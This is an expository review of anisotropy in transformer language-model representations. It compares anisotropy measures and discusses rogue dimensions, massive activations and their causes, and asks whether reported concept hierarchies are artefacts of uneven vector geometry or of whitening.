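# Anisotropy and apparent hierarchy in language-model representations

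## The question and the terms it needs

Language models built on the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current text generators, turn each piece of a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers have reported two properties of how these vectors are arranged. The first is anisotropy, which means that the vectors are spread unevenly over directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that in almost every layer of three early language models, the vectors of randomly chosen words tend to point the same way. The second is hierarchy. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported that vectors in the models Gemma and LLaMA-3 reflect how general concepts branch into specific ones, as "organism" branches into "animal"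 and "plant", and "animal" into "mammal" and "bird".

Both findings rest on angles and distances between the same kind of vectors, so the tree may be a by-product of the uneven spread or of the steps researchers take to correct for it. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this criticism most sharply. It repeats the procedure of Park and colleagues with five categories of unrelated objects, then with untrained, random output vectors, and finds much the same right angles that Park and colleagues had read as hierarchy. It explains that the procedure begins with whitening, which centres the vectors and rescales them so that the variance is equal in every direction, and that two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. On this account, the right angles are due more to the correction for anisotropy than to anisotropy itself. The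 criticism applies to one kind of test for hierarchy, and other tests have their own weaknesses.

### Tokens, layers and vectors

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma-2B, a small model that several of the studies use, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A table of input embeddings supplies a starting vector for each token, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Within each layer, self-attention lets each token's vector take in information from the vectors of other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Ethayarajh counts the input embeddings as layer 0, so a text of 50 tokens in the 12-layer version of GPT-2 yields 50 × 13 = 650 vectors. The vector for "bank" does not depend on the surrounding sentence at layer 0, but in higher layers the "bank" of a river and the "bank"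 that lends money have different hidden states.

At the top of the stack the model needs a probability for each possible next token. Every token y in the vocabulary has a fixed output vector for this purpose, its *unembedding vector* u(y). The inner product of that vector with the last hidden state h (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add) gives the token's score, and the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

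P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(y′)), with the sum over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary.

As Park and colleagues note, this formula does not fully determine the geometry of the unembedding vectors. Adding the same vector c to all of them changes every score by h · c, which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Transforming the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix also leaves every score unchanged if h undergoes the matching inverse transformation. The angles between unembedding vectors can therefore change a great deal without changing the model's outputs. Anyone who wants to find meaning in those angles has to choose an origin and a scale first, and the measured angles depend on that choice.

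### Angle and distance

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between the end points of the two vectors.

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 and a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The vectors (1, 0) and (5, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, even though their distance is larger, at 4. Adding (10, 10) to both vectors in the first pair gives (11, 10) and (10, 11). Their distance is still √2, but their cosine similarity rises to 220/221, or about 0.995.

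A raw cosine similarity therefore means little without a baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.95. If random pairs of words average 0, the sentence has hardly affected the word's vector. If random pairs average 0.99, the sentence has affected it strongly, since the word's vectors are less alike than those of random pairs.

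### Offset, dominant dimensions, outliers

The (10, 10) in the example is a *common offset*, a mean vector that all the points share. Most authors mean this offset when they say that a language model's vectors lie in a narrow cone. *Lost in State Space* (2026) states that all pairs then show high similarity regardless of their content. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the offset as the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. This ratio is near 1 when the vectors strongly share a direction and near 0 when they cancel out.

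Points can also spread unevenly around their mean. The covariance matrix describes this spread: it holds the variance of each coordinate and, for each pair of coordinates, a number for how far the two rise and fall together. Its eigenvectors are the *principal components*, a set of perpendicular directions. The first runs along the greatest variance in the data, and each later one along the greatest variance that remains. The eigenvalue λ of each component is the variance along it. A coordinate or principal component with a disproportionate share of the total is a *dominant dimension*. The *participation ratio* condenses all n eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

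participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If all eigenvalues are equal, the ratio is n. If a single component carries all the variance, it is 1.

Points can have a dominant dimension without a common offset. The four points (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have variances of 100 and 1, so their participation ratio is 101²/10,001, or 1.02, and they lie almost on a line. But their mean is zero, and the average cosine similarity of two independent random draws from them is also zero. By Ethayarajh's criterion, isotropic (evenly spread) vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0, but this example shows that an average of 0 does not establish an even spread. A common offset can also occur without a dominant dimension, because the covariance matrix is computed from deviations from the mean, so shifting every point by (10, 10) leaves the participation ratio unchanged.

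*Outlier tokens* are a separate phenomenon. These are tokens, often the first in the text, whose hidden states are far longer than the others. Suppose that 999 hidden states centre on zero and spread evenly over 100 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, so that a typical one has a length of about 10, and that one more has a length of 1,000. This single outlier lowers the participation ratio from 100 to about 1.2 by creating a dominant dimension that the other 999 do not share.

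The degree of anisotropy varies between models. For instance, *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) notes that the Pythia family has less than other transformers. The causes of anisotropy are still in dispute. Earlier work attributed it to uneven word frequencies, but *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) also found it in character-based models, which word frequencies should not affect in the same way, and linked it to self-attention by studying untrained layers.

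Anisotropy can also come from real structure. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that vectors cannot be both evenly spread and divided into clusters. If a model's vectors formed one group for animals and another for plants, the direction from one group to the other would carry a large share of the variance and count as a dominant dimension. A correction that flattens every dominant dimension would therefore weaken the division between animals and plants.

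### What could count as a hierarchy

Most of the claims about concepts use WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, or synsets, and links each synset to more general ones by the relation "is a": a bird is an animal, an animal is an organism. A synset can have more than one parent, so the full graph is not strictly a tree. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, keep a single parent for each noun before they measure distances. One of their examples is a taxonomy of seven nodes. "Organism" branches into "animal" and "plant", "animal" into "bird" and "fish", and "plant" into "flower" and "tree". The distance between two nodes is the number of links on the path between them:

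| | organism | animal | plant | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| animal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| plant | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| bird | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| fish | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| flower | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| tree | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A parse tree is a different kind of tree, which links the words of a sentence by grammar. In "The bird left the tree", both nouns attach to the verb, so "bird" and "tree" are two links apart in the parse tree but four apart in the taxonomy. Hidden states that matched one set of distances would not match the other, so the claim that they "encode hierarchy" is incomplete unless we specify which tree.

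Some researchers ask whether the distances among a set of points equal, or nearly equal, the path lengths in *some* tree, without specifying the tree in advance or labeling its branches. The points need not include the places where the tree forks. Without "organism", "animal" and "plant", the distances of 2 and 4 among the other four words in the table still fit a tree. This version of the question is easy to apply to any model because it needs no dictionary or grammar. But a good fit doesn't show what the branches represent, or whether they represent anything.

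Word frequency is one candidate explanation for apparent hierarchy. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) cites an observation that a GPT model's token embeddings have a strongly tree-like geometry, with frequent tokens near the origin and rare ones farther out. It treats this as a sign of a latent tree, an interpretation that has some appeal because general words are often common. However, in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors in any case, and warn that the geometry people see may largely reflect syntax and frequency rather than meaning. An ordering from common to rare is therefore weak evidence for a taxonomy unless the comparison controls for frequency.

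### The evidence on offer

Distance statistics test the unlabelled version of the claim. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt at one layer, samples groups of four, and computes the four-point delta, which is zero when the distances fit a tree exactly. The paper distinguishes this from measures of anisotropy, which describe spread, and cautions that a low value does not prove that the model stores an explicit tree. The paper also divides by the largest distance in the set, which a single outlier token can make very large, so the result can be low whether or not the remaining tokens form a tree.

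A second body of work starts from a known taxonomy and looks for directions in the space that reflect it. Park and colleagues estimate a *concept vector* meant to represent membership in each WordNet category. They reason that making the output more likely to concern an animal should not change the relative odds of a mammal and a bird. From this they derive that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal". The vectors for "bird" and "animal" themselves are not perpendicular. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0) and "bird" is (1, 1), their difference is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal", but the cosine similarity of the two concept vectors is 0.71. Nava and Wyart look at principal components instead. In their seven-node example, the second component separates animals from plants, and the next two, which are equal in size, contain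 the splits between bird and fish and between flower and tree.

Trained probes are the most flexible tool. A probe is a small model, often a linear map, that researchers fit to hidden states to predict some property, such as the distance between two words in WordNet or in a parse tree. Using such maps, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that information about hierarchy lies in a low-dimensional subspace, which differs between domains such as places and persons. Because the researcher supplies the tree as the training target, a probe can pick out a faint pattern that contributes little to the overall geometry. Researchers therefore need to compare its performance with how well the same probe does on data without a hierarchy.

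This matters to interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does from its internal workings, because researchers want to act on the patterns they find. If the "animal" direction is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "fish" because the model represents the two distinctions separately, then adding the "animal" vector to a hidden state should steer the text towards animals without favouring birds over fish. If whitening produced the right angle by making most directions nearly perpendicular, the angle isn't evidence of what the model has learned and gives no reason to expect this result. A pattern can also be genuine without being a mechanism for handling hierarchy. Nava and Wyart show that vectors built only from how often words occur near one another, without a transformer, have nearly the same right angles between concepts. Sakata and colleagues compared how well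 their probes decode hierarchy with how much the decoded features affect the model's output, and the two did not match.

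## Measuring how anisotropic hidden states are

Researchers use at least five measures of anisotropy, often only one in a given paper. Some measures respond only to a common offset and others only to dominant dimensions, so a very uneven set of vectors can score as perfectly even on one of them. Some disagreements about how anisotropic language models are result from the use of different measures.

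### The measures

The simplest is the *mean cosine similarity* of random pairs:

mean cosine = average of (x · y) / (|x| |y|) over randomly drawn x and y

Mean cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions. If we rescale every vector to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector's pair with itself, equals the squared length of the rescaled vectors' mean. Mean cosine similarity therefore measures the offset the vectors share, and it can't detect a dominant dimension in a set of vectors that is symmetric around zero.

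The *top-component share* is the fraction of the variance that lies along the first principal component:

top-component share = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) centre the vectors, then measure anisotropy as the first component's share of the variance. Without centring, a large common offset can dominate the first component, and the score no longer distinguishes that offset from variance concentrated in one direction. Even with centring, the score doesn't show how the remaining variance is spread.

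The participation ratio uses all the eigenvalues. So does the *effective rank*, which some papers call RankMe. It starts from the singular values σ of the data matrix, which for centred data are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σ σ

The *partition-function measure* goes back to Arora and colleagues and to Mu and Viswanath, who worked on word vectors before transformers became standard. For a unit vector c, let Z(c) be the sum of exp(c · v) over all the vectors v in the vocabulary. The measure is then

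I = (smallest Z(c)) / (largest Z(c)), over all unit vectors c

and equals 1 if no direction is favoured. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) calls the exact search over all directions infeasible and substitutes one minus the mean cosine. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, instead search only the eigenvectors of the vocabulary matrix multiplied by its own transpose.

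*IsoScore*, which Rudman and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the covariance matrix with that of a perfectly even cloud. It takes the variances along the n principal components, scales that list to length √n, measures its distance from a list of ones, and converts the distance to a score between 0 and 1. The algebra simplifies to

IsoScore = (participation ratio − 1) / (n − 1)

so the two carry the same information.

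A small example, simple enough to check by hand, shows how much the measures differ. It uses three very large sets of vectors, each with 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates. In the first set, every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second set is the same except that one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10. The third set adds the same offset, of length 20, to every vector in the first.

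| | Even | One coordinate with standard deviation 10 | Offset of length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top-component share | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 3.9 | 100 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Partition-function measure | 1 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |

In the second set, one variance is 100 and the other 99 are 1, for a total of 199. The top-component share is 100/199, or about 50%, and the participation ratio is 199²/(100² + 99) = 39,601/10,099, or 3.9. The effective rank of the same data is 88, because it uses standard deviations, which give much more weight to the 99 small coordinates. Putting variances into the entropy formula instead gives about 20. The same cloud can have an "effective dimension" of 4, 20 or 88, so comparing papers requires first checking which formula each one used.

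The partition-function measure is the only one in the table that responds to both kinds of unevenness, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The substitute, one minus the mean cosine, gives the second set a perfect isotropy score, while the original measure gives it a score near zero. The exponential also makes the original measure depend on scale. Dividing every vector in the second set by 10 changes no angles but raises the score from 3 × 10⁻²² to 0.61. The formula therefore doesn't support Kulkarni and colleagues' description of the measure as insensitive to magnitude. They warn that it is unreliable for samples of hidden states and compute it only for the complete set of unembedding vectors.

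A comparison of six recent models shows how much can hang on scale. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, examined their input embedding tables, which are layer 0 and not the deeper hidden states, and reported two numbers for each:

| Model | Mean cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
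| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Excluding SmolLM2 as the smallest and least trained model, Shravan concludes that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model. With SmolLM2 included, the factor is 10. By mean cosine, however, GPT-OSS ranks fourth of the six models. When the vectors in a table have similar lengths, the mean cosine is roughly the square of the mean vector's length divided by a typical vector's length. On that assumption, a typical vector would be about 98 long in GPT-OSS and about 1 long in Llama. The large mean in GPT-OSS would then mostly reflect the very large numbers in its table, and SmolLM2 would have by far the narrowest cone.

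### Narrow cones and the few dimensions behind them

A high mean cosine between hidden states is evidence that they lie in a narrow cone. Ethayarajh ran sentences from public similarity benchmarks through BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, kept the words that occurred in at least five different contexts, and estimated each layer's mean cosine from 1,000 random word occurrences. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also had higher values in higher layers, although BERT peaked one layer before the end. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds word vectors from characters without context, was close to isotropic. Since nearly all the later layers were more anisotropic than the input layers, Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to putting words into context, or at least a by-product of it.

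A mean cosine near 1 sounds like a property of the whole space. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that it usually comes from a handful of coordinates. The inner product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine splits into one term for each:

contribution of coordinate i = average of xᵢyᵢ / (|x| |y|)

Timkey and van Schijndel computed how much each coordinate contributes to the mean cosine similarity, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and four models with 768 coordinates each. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total. In the last layer of GPT-2, where the mean cosine was 0.885, the top three coordinates supplied 76%, 13% and 8%. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate supplied 88% of a mean cosine of 0.506, and in layer 11 of XLNet, one supplied more than 99% of a mean cosine of 0.981. Two older sets of word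 vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe, had mean cosines of only 0.13 and 0.10, and no coordinate dominated. The cone of hidden states in these transformers therefore runs along one or a few coordinate axes. They call these coordinates *rogue dimensions*.

Rogue dimensions have values that centre far from zero and also vary a lot. In XLNet's last layer, the leading coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A coordinate that was large but constant would raise every cosine similarity without changing which pairs are most alike. To test whether the rogue dimensions also account for the differences between pairs, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and correlated the new cosine similarities with the old ones. With the top coordinate removed, the new similarities explained 5% of the variance in the originals for BERT's layer 11 and 3% for XLNet's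 last layer. For GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed, but only 23% with three removed. Removal made far less difference in the early layers, and almost none in the input embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet.

These coordinates affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that contributed most to the cosine were not the ones that affected the output most, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the values of rogue dimensions correlate strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation.

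### Massive activations

Position and punctuation also matter in newer and larger models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a very small number of entries in the hidden states are far larger than the rest, for example by a factor of 100,000. In LLaMA2-7B, these *massive activations* occur in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. Massive activations are the usual cause of the outlier tokens described in the previous section. The values of these activations hardly depend on the input. Sun and colleagues argue that they act as constant terms the model needs, and that they draw attention towards the tokens that carry them.

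The tokens that have massive activations differ between models. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B the first full stop has them and the opening word does not. If the text begins with the special start token, that token has them instead of the full stop. The position of the outlier in a study of Mistral-7B therefore depends on whether the study includes the start token.

Very large activations can also cause practical problems. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma-3 exceeded about 65,500, the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, and became infinite.

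*House of Cards* traces massive activations to an early layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the source to a single input coordinate of that network. Within a given model, it is the same coordinate for every input. When its value gets high enough in some models, or low enough in others, the network's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its final weight matrix. Those columns have very large entries in the coordinates where massive activations appear, so the output does too.

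Rogue dimensions and massive activations both produce dominant coordinates, but they can differ in how many tokens they affect. Mean cosine weights every token equally, so a value of 0.9 requires most tokens to share a direction. Covariance measures weight each token by its squared distance from the mean, which is why a single outlier could control the participation ratio in the previous section's example. Suppose each text has 128 tokens. The first token always has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and the other 127 are spread evenly around zero over 100 dimensions with a variance of 1. The mean cosine is then about 0.00006, which looks isotropic, but the top-component share is about 99%. Recomputing both measures without the first token and the first few punctuation marks shows whether the dominant coordinate comes from those few tokens or from most tokens.

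Ethayarajh and Razzhigaev and colleagues report different layers as the most anisotropic, possibly because they use different measures. Ethayarajh, using the mean cosine, finds that GPT-2's hidden states are most anisotropic in the top layer. Razzhigaev and colleagues, using the top-component share on text from Wikipedia, find a bell-shaped curve that peaks in the middle layers of decoders, the models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Falcon. The curve is flatter in encoders such as BERT, which read the whole text at once. A few massive activations that appeared in an early layer and shrank before the last would produce the decoder curve while barely changing the mean cosine. Neither paper separates out the outlier tokens to test this.

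### Rare tokens and the shared drift

The oldest explanation for the cone starts from the training objective. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. With the softmax formula from the previous section, the correction to a token's unembedding vector u(y) is proportional to

(1 − P(y)) h if y came next, and −P(y) h if it did not

where h is the last hidden state. A frequent token gets a mixture of the two. A token that almost never occurs gets nearly all its corrections from the second expression, so it moves steadily away from the hidden states. If the hidden states have any direction in common, all the rare and unused tokens move the same way.

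Gao and colleagues proposed this mechanism in 2019 and called the result representation degeneration. According to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Biś and colleagues (2021) described the cone as a drift of all the vectors in one shared direction, caused by repeated updates to rare tokens, and showed that subtracting the average vector makes the set almost isotropic. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so nothing in the model's output counteracts the drift. Many models use the same table for input embeddings and unembedding vectors, and in those models the drift also affects the network's input.

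Some experimental evidence suggests that word frequency contributes to anisotropy. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* changed the training objective so that part of each update goes to tokens with a similar mix of grammatical categories. A rare verb's representation is then also updated whenever a common verb appears. In an eight-layer model trained on about 10 million tokens, this lowered both the mean cosine of the hidden states and the model's bias toward sentences with frequent words. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes from one very small model, and smoothing also pulls grammatically similar tokens together, which could itself affect the mean cosine.

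Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables, and varied the training settings one by one. Small batches lowered the effective rank of the unembedding vectors. They think this is plausible under the rare-token account, because frequent tokens dominate a small batch and push many vectors in similar directions, while rare tokens get sparse and inconsistent corrections. Using little weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also lowered the effective rank. Models with a high effective rank tended to perform well, but not always, and some with a low rank also did well. They advise comparing geometry only between models trained under matched settings.

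Their results also limit what rare tokens can explain. The final-layer hidden states of the last token in each input had a low mean cosine, and they had a higher effective rank and varied much less between training settings than the unembedding vectors. The geometry of the two sets of vectors did not change together across those settings. The rare-token mechanism acts directly on the unembedding vectors, so a cone among those vectors does not prove that there is one among hidden states.

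Bernas and colleagues tracked each token's input embedding over successive checkpoints and found that frequent tokens stay closer to their own average position. The correlation between log frequency and that distance was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, but weak or absent in the multilingual encoder EuroBERT. They argue that such tight clustering hides the curvature of the space and leaves a few locally flat directions, which training then reinforces.

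To test this, Bernas and colleagues took the leading principal components of ten models' hidden states early in training and measured how much of the training gradient (the signal by which weights change) falls along them. Early on, these directions often received more than ten times as much gradient per dimension as an equal number of perpendicular directions. Late in training the ratio was usually smaller. In the last layer of the smaller EuroBERT, it fell from 18.6 to 1.7. They also applied a version of IsoScore to the gradients rather than the hidden states, and found that removing the leading directions usually made the gradients more even. They conclude that anisotropy develops mainly in the early phase. The result fits a self-reinforcing process but doesn't show that one created the anisotropy, because the gradient they compute is a sum of terms that each contain the centred hidden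 state as a factor. Directions in which hidden states vary most will therefore tend to receive more gradient whatever caused the variation, and the comparison directions match them in number but not in variance.

### The dispute over self-attention

Word frequency cannot be the only cause of anisotropy, because character-based models have it too. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* found a high mean cosine in at least one layer of every character-based model it tested. The values were highest in the models that both read and predict characters or bytes. The three speech models in the study had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer.

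The paper attributes anisotropy to self-attention. Each token's hidden state yields a *query* and a *key*, and a token attends to the tokens whose keys have a large inner product with its query. A softmax turns these inner products into weights, which are sharp when a few tokens get nearly all the weight. When the researchers added a common offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, the attention weights became sharper and the outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than the inputs. They also found that as a version of BERT trained, its attention sharpened, and its average query and average key came to point in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. They interpret this to mean that training requires sharp attention, which develops as queries and keys drift, and that this drift leaves the hidden states anisotropic.

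This account needs more support for the step from larger inner products to sharper attention weights. The inner product of the average query and the average key is the same for every token a model could attend to, so it cancels in the softmax, just as a shared shift of the unembedding vectors does. Sharper weights must therefore come from differences between individual keys and the average key. An average query can sharpen the weights by giving higher scores to the same kind of key at every position, but larger inner products alone don't show that this is happening.

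"Inherent" is also too strong for the paper's own data. Among the vision transformers, MiT was isotropic and ViT had a low mean cosine in all layers, so self-attention is not enough to produce a high mean cosine. It is not necessary either, since Ethayarajh found a narrow cone in the upper layers of ELMo, a recurrent network without transformer-style self-attention.

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report a counterexample among language models, finding that the larger Pythia models are isotropic. They attribute this to the final layer norm, which these models optimise for isotropy during training. A layer norm brings each hidden state to a standard size, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. A small factor can shrink a dominant coordinate and a suitable constant can cancel an offset, so the layer norm's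 outputs can be far more isotropic than its inputs.

That would explain why other researchers find the same family anisotropic. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* measured the hidden states between layers of Pythia-1.4B on about 500,000 tokens of text, and found a low IsoScore and a single principal component with a disproportionate share of the variance. Razzhigaev and colleagues saw the top component's share in Pythia-2.8B grow during training and then level off. These results and Machina and Mercer's can both be right if "Pythia is isotropic" refers only to the vectors after the final layer norm. In that case, Machina and Mercer have refuted the claim that transformers must produce anisotropic outputs, but they haven't shown that the intermediate layers are isotropic, and many tests for hierarchy use those layers.

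The best evidence that attention contributes to anisotropy comes from models that use less of it or none. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* compares Pythia and Falcon with Mamba and FalconMamba, which are *state-space models* that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of letting tokens attend to one another. The state-space models had a higher effective rank in all but the last layers, a higher IsoScore, and a smaller top-component share. In Jamba2, which has both attention and Mamba layers, the effective rank fell and the top component's share rose after each attention layer, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed the change. (The paper's text also describes IsoScore as rising after attention layers, which would mean a more even spread and is probably an error.) Since the pattern repeats within one trained network, differences in training data or vocabulary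 can't explain it.

However, all three measures are sensitive to outlier tokens. Massive activations steer attention, a role they could not have in a network without attention. Part of the gap between the two kinds of model could therefore come from a few extreme tokens. Repeating the comparison without those tokens would show how much of the gap remains.

The dominant direction also seems to hold little of the factual content. The same study trained probes to read facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital from the hidden states, then removed the leading principal components. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in transformers and state-space models, although the first component explains far more of the variance in transformers.

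## What anisotropy does to distances, and what each correction does

Tests for hierarchy use distances or angles between vectors, and each part of anisotropy distorts them differently. Whether a test needs a correction therefore depends on the statistic it uses, and some corrections damage a real hierarchy more than the anisotropy did. The numerical examples in this section use no model data, so readers can check them by hand or with a short script.

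### A common offset

We can write any two vectors of a set as m + r and m + s, where m is the common offset and r and s are the *remainders*, the parts that differ from token to token. The difference between the vectors is r − s, so the offset has no effect on Euclidean distances or on anything that depends only on them, such as nearest neighbours or the four-point delta.

Cosine similarity does change. In the simplest case, the offset has length 3, and every remainder has length 1 and is perpendicular to the offset. Each full vector then has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, and

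cosine of (m + r) and (m + s) = (9 + r · s) / 10

Two unrelated tokens, whose remainders have a cosine of 0, now have a cosine of 0.90, and two related tokens, whose remainders have a cosine of 0.5, now have a cosine of 0.95. The pairs look almost equally similar because the offset divides every cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) by 10, here from 1 and 0.5 to 0.10 and 0.05. This preserves the 2 to 1 ratio, the ranking of distances, and any relative delta computed from them. Angles are slightly less robust, since 90° and 60° become 25.8° and 18.2°, which lowers their ratio from 1.5 to 1.42.

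Real hidden states may not meet either condition. Suppose first that the remainders differ in length. Two unrelated tokens with remainders of length 0.5 have a cosine of 9/9.25, or 0.97. Two related tokens whose remainders have length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with each other have a cosine of (9 + 2)/13, or 0.85, so the unrelated pair looks more similar than the related one. With a large offset, cosine similarity partly measures how short the remainders are, and if their length varies with word frequency, the similarities will too.

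The remainders may also have a component along the offset. They average to zero, so if some point partly along the offset, others must point partly against it. For example, two pairs of tokens could have remainders of length 1, with both remainders extending 0.8 along the offset in the first pair and 0.8 against it in the second. In each pair, the parts of the two remainders perpendicular to the offset have length 0.6 and are perpendicular to each other. Both pairs then have a Euclidean distance of 0.85 and a cosine of 0.64 between the remainders. But the raw cosine distance is 0.024 in the first pair and 0.069 in the second, nearly three times as much.

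### Dominant dimensions

Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over coordinates, and each coordinate's average contribution is proportional to its variance. The previous section's example has 99 coordinates with standard deviation 1 and one with standard deviation 10, and that one coordinate contributes about half of the average squared distance.

The large coordinate affects rankings much more, because rankings depend on how distances differ from pair to pair. If a coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the squared difference between two random vectors in that coordinate has variance 8σ⁴. This variance is 80,000 for the large coordinate and 792 for the other 99 combined, so the large coordinate accounts for 99% of the variation in squared distance. Ranking pairs by distance is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by their difference in that coordinate.

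Suppose the first of three coordinates follows a token's position in the text, as some rogue dimensions do, and the other two reflect meaning. Let "sparrow" be (0, 1, 0), "robin" (10, 1, 0) and "hammer" (1, 0, 1). "Sparrow" is 10 away from "robin" but only 1.7 from "hammer", because "hammer" occurs closer to it in the text. If we divide the first coordinate by 10, the distances become 1 and 1.4, so "robin" is now the nearest neighbour. Centring would not help, because it doesn't change the differences between vectors.

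A strong dominant dimension also distorts cosine similarity, pushing each cosine towards 1 or −1 depending on whether the two vectors have the same sign in that dimension. When a single dimension carries nearly all the variance, the points lie almost on a line, which is a tree without branches.

### Outlier tokens

An outlier token affects few distances but greatly increases the largest one. In the earlier example, 999 hidden states in 100 dimensions have a length of about 10, and one has a length of 1,000. Two ordinary tokens are typically about 14 apart, and the farthest two are about 19 apart. The outlier is about 1,000 away from all of them. The ordinary tokens keep their nearest neighbours, but any statistic that divides by the largest distance falls by a factor of about 50.

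The outlier barely changes the four-point delta itself. If one of the four points is the outlier, each of the three distance sums includes exactly one long distance to it, so most of the excess cancels when we subtract one sum from another. In this example, the average delta is about half a unit whether or not the group includes the outlier. The relative delta drops because the outlier increases its denominator, which makes 999 random vectors look about 50 times more tree-like. The statistic that Yang and colleagues use has this weakness.

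| Statistic | Common offset | Dominant dimension | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Raises it, and changes rankings if remainders differ in length or lean along the offset | Pushes it towards 1 or −1 | Changes only pairs with that token |
| Euclidean distances and nearest neighbours | No effect | Can control the ranking | Changes only pairs with that token |
| Relative delta from Euclidean distances | No effect | Can lower it | Lowers it |
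| Principal components of centred data | No effect | Becomes the first component | Can become the first component |

### Centring and length normalisation

*Centring* removes the common offset by subtracting the mean vector μ from every vector. It preserves all Euclidean distances, the covariance matrix and the principal components, but discards the original position of zero and the lengths measured from it.

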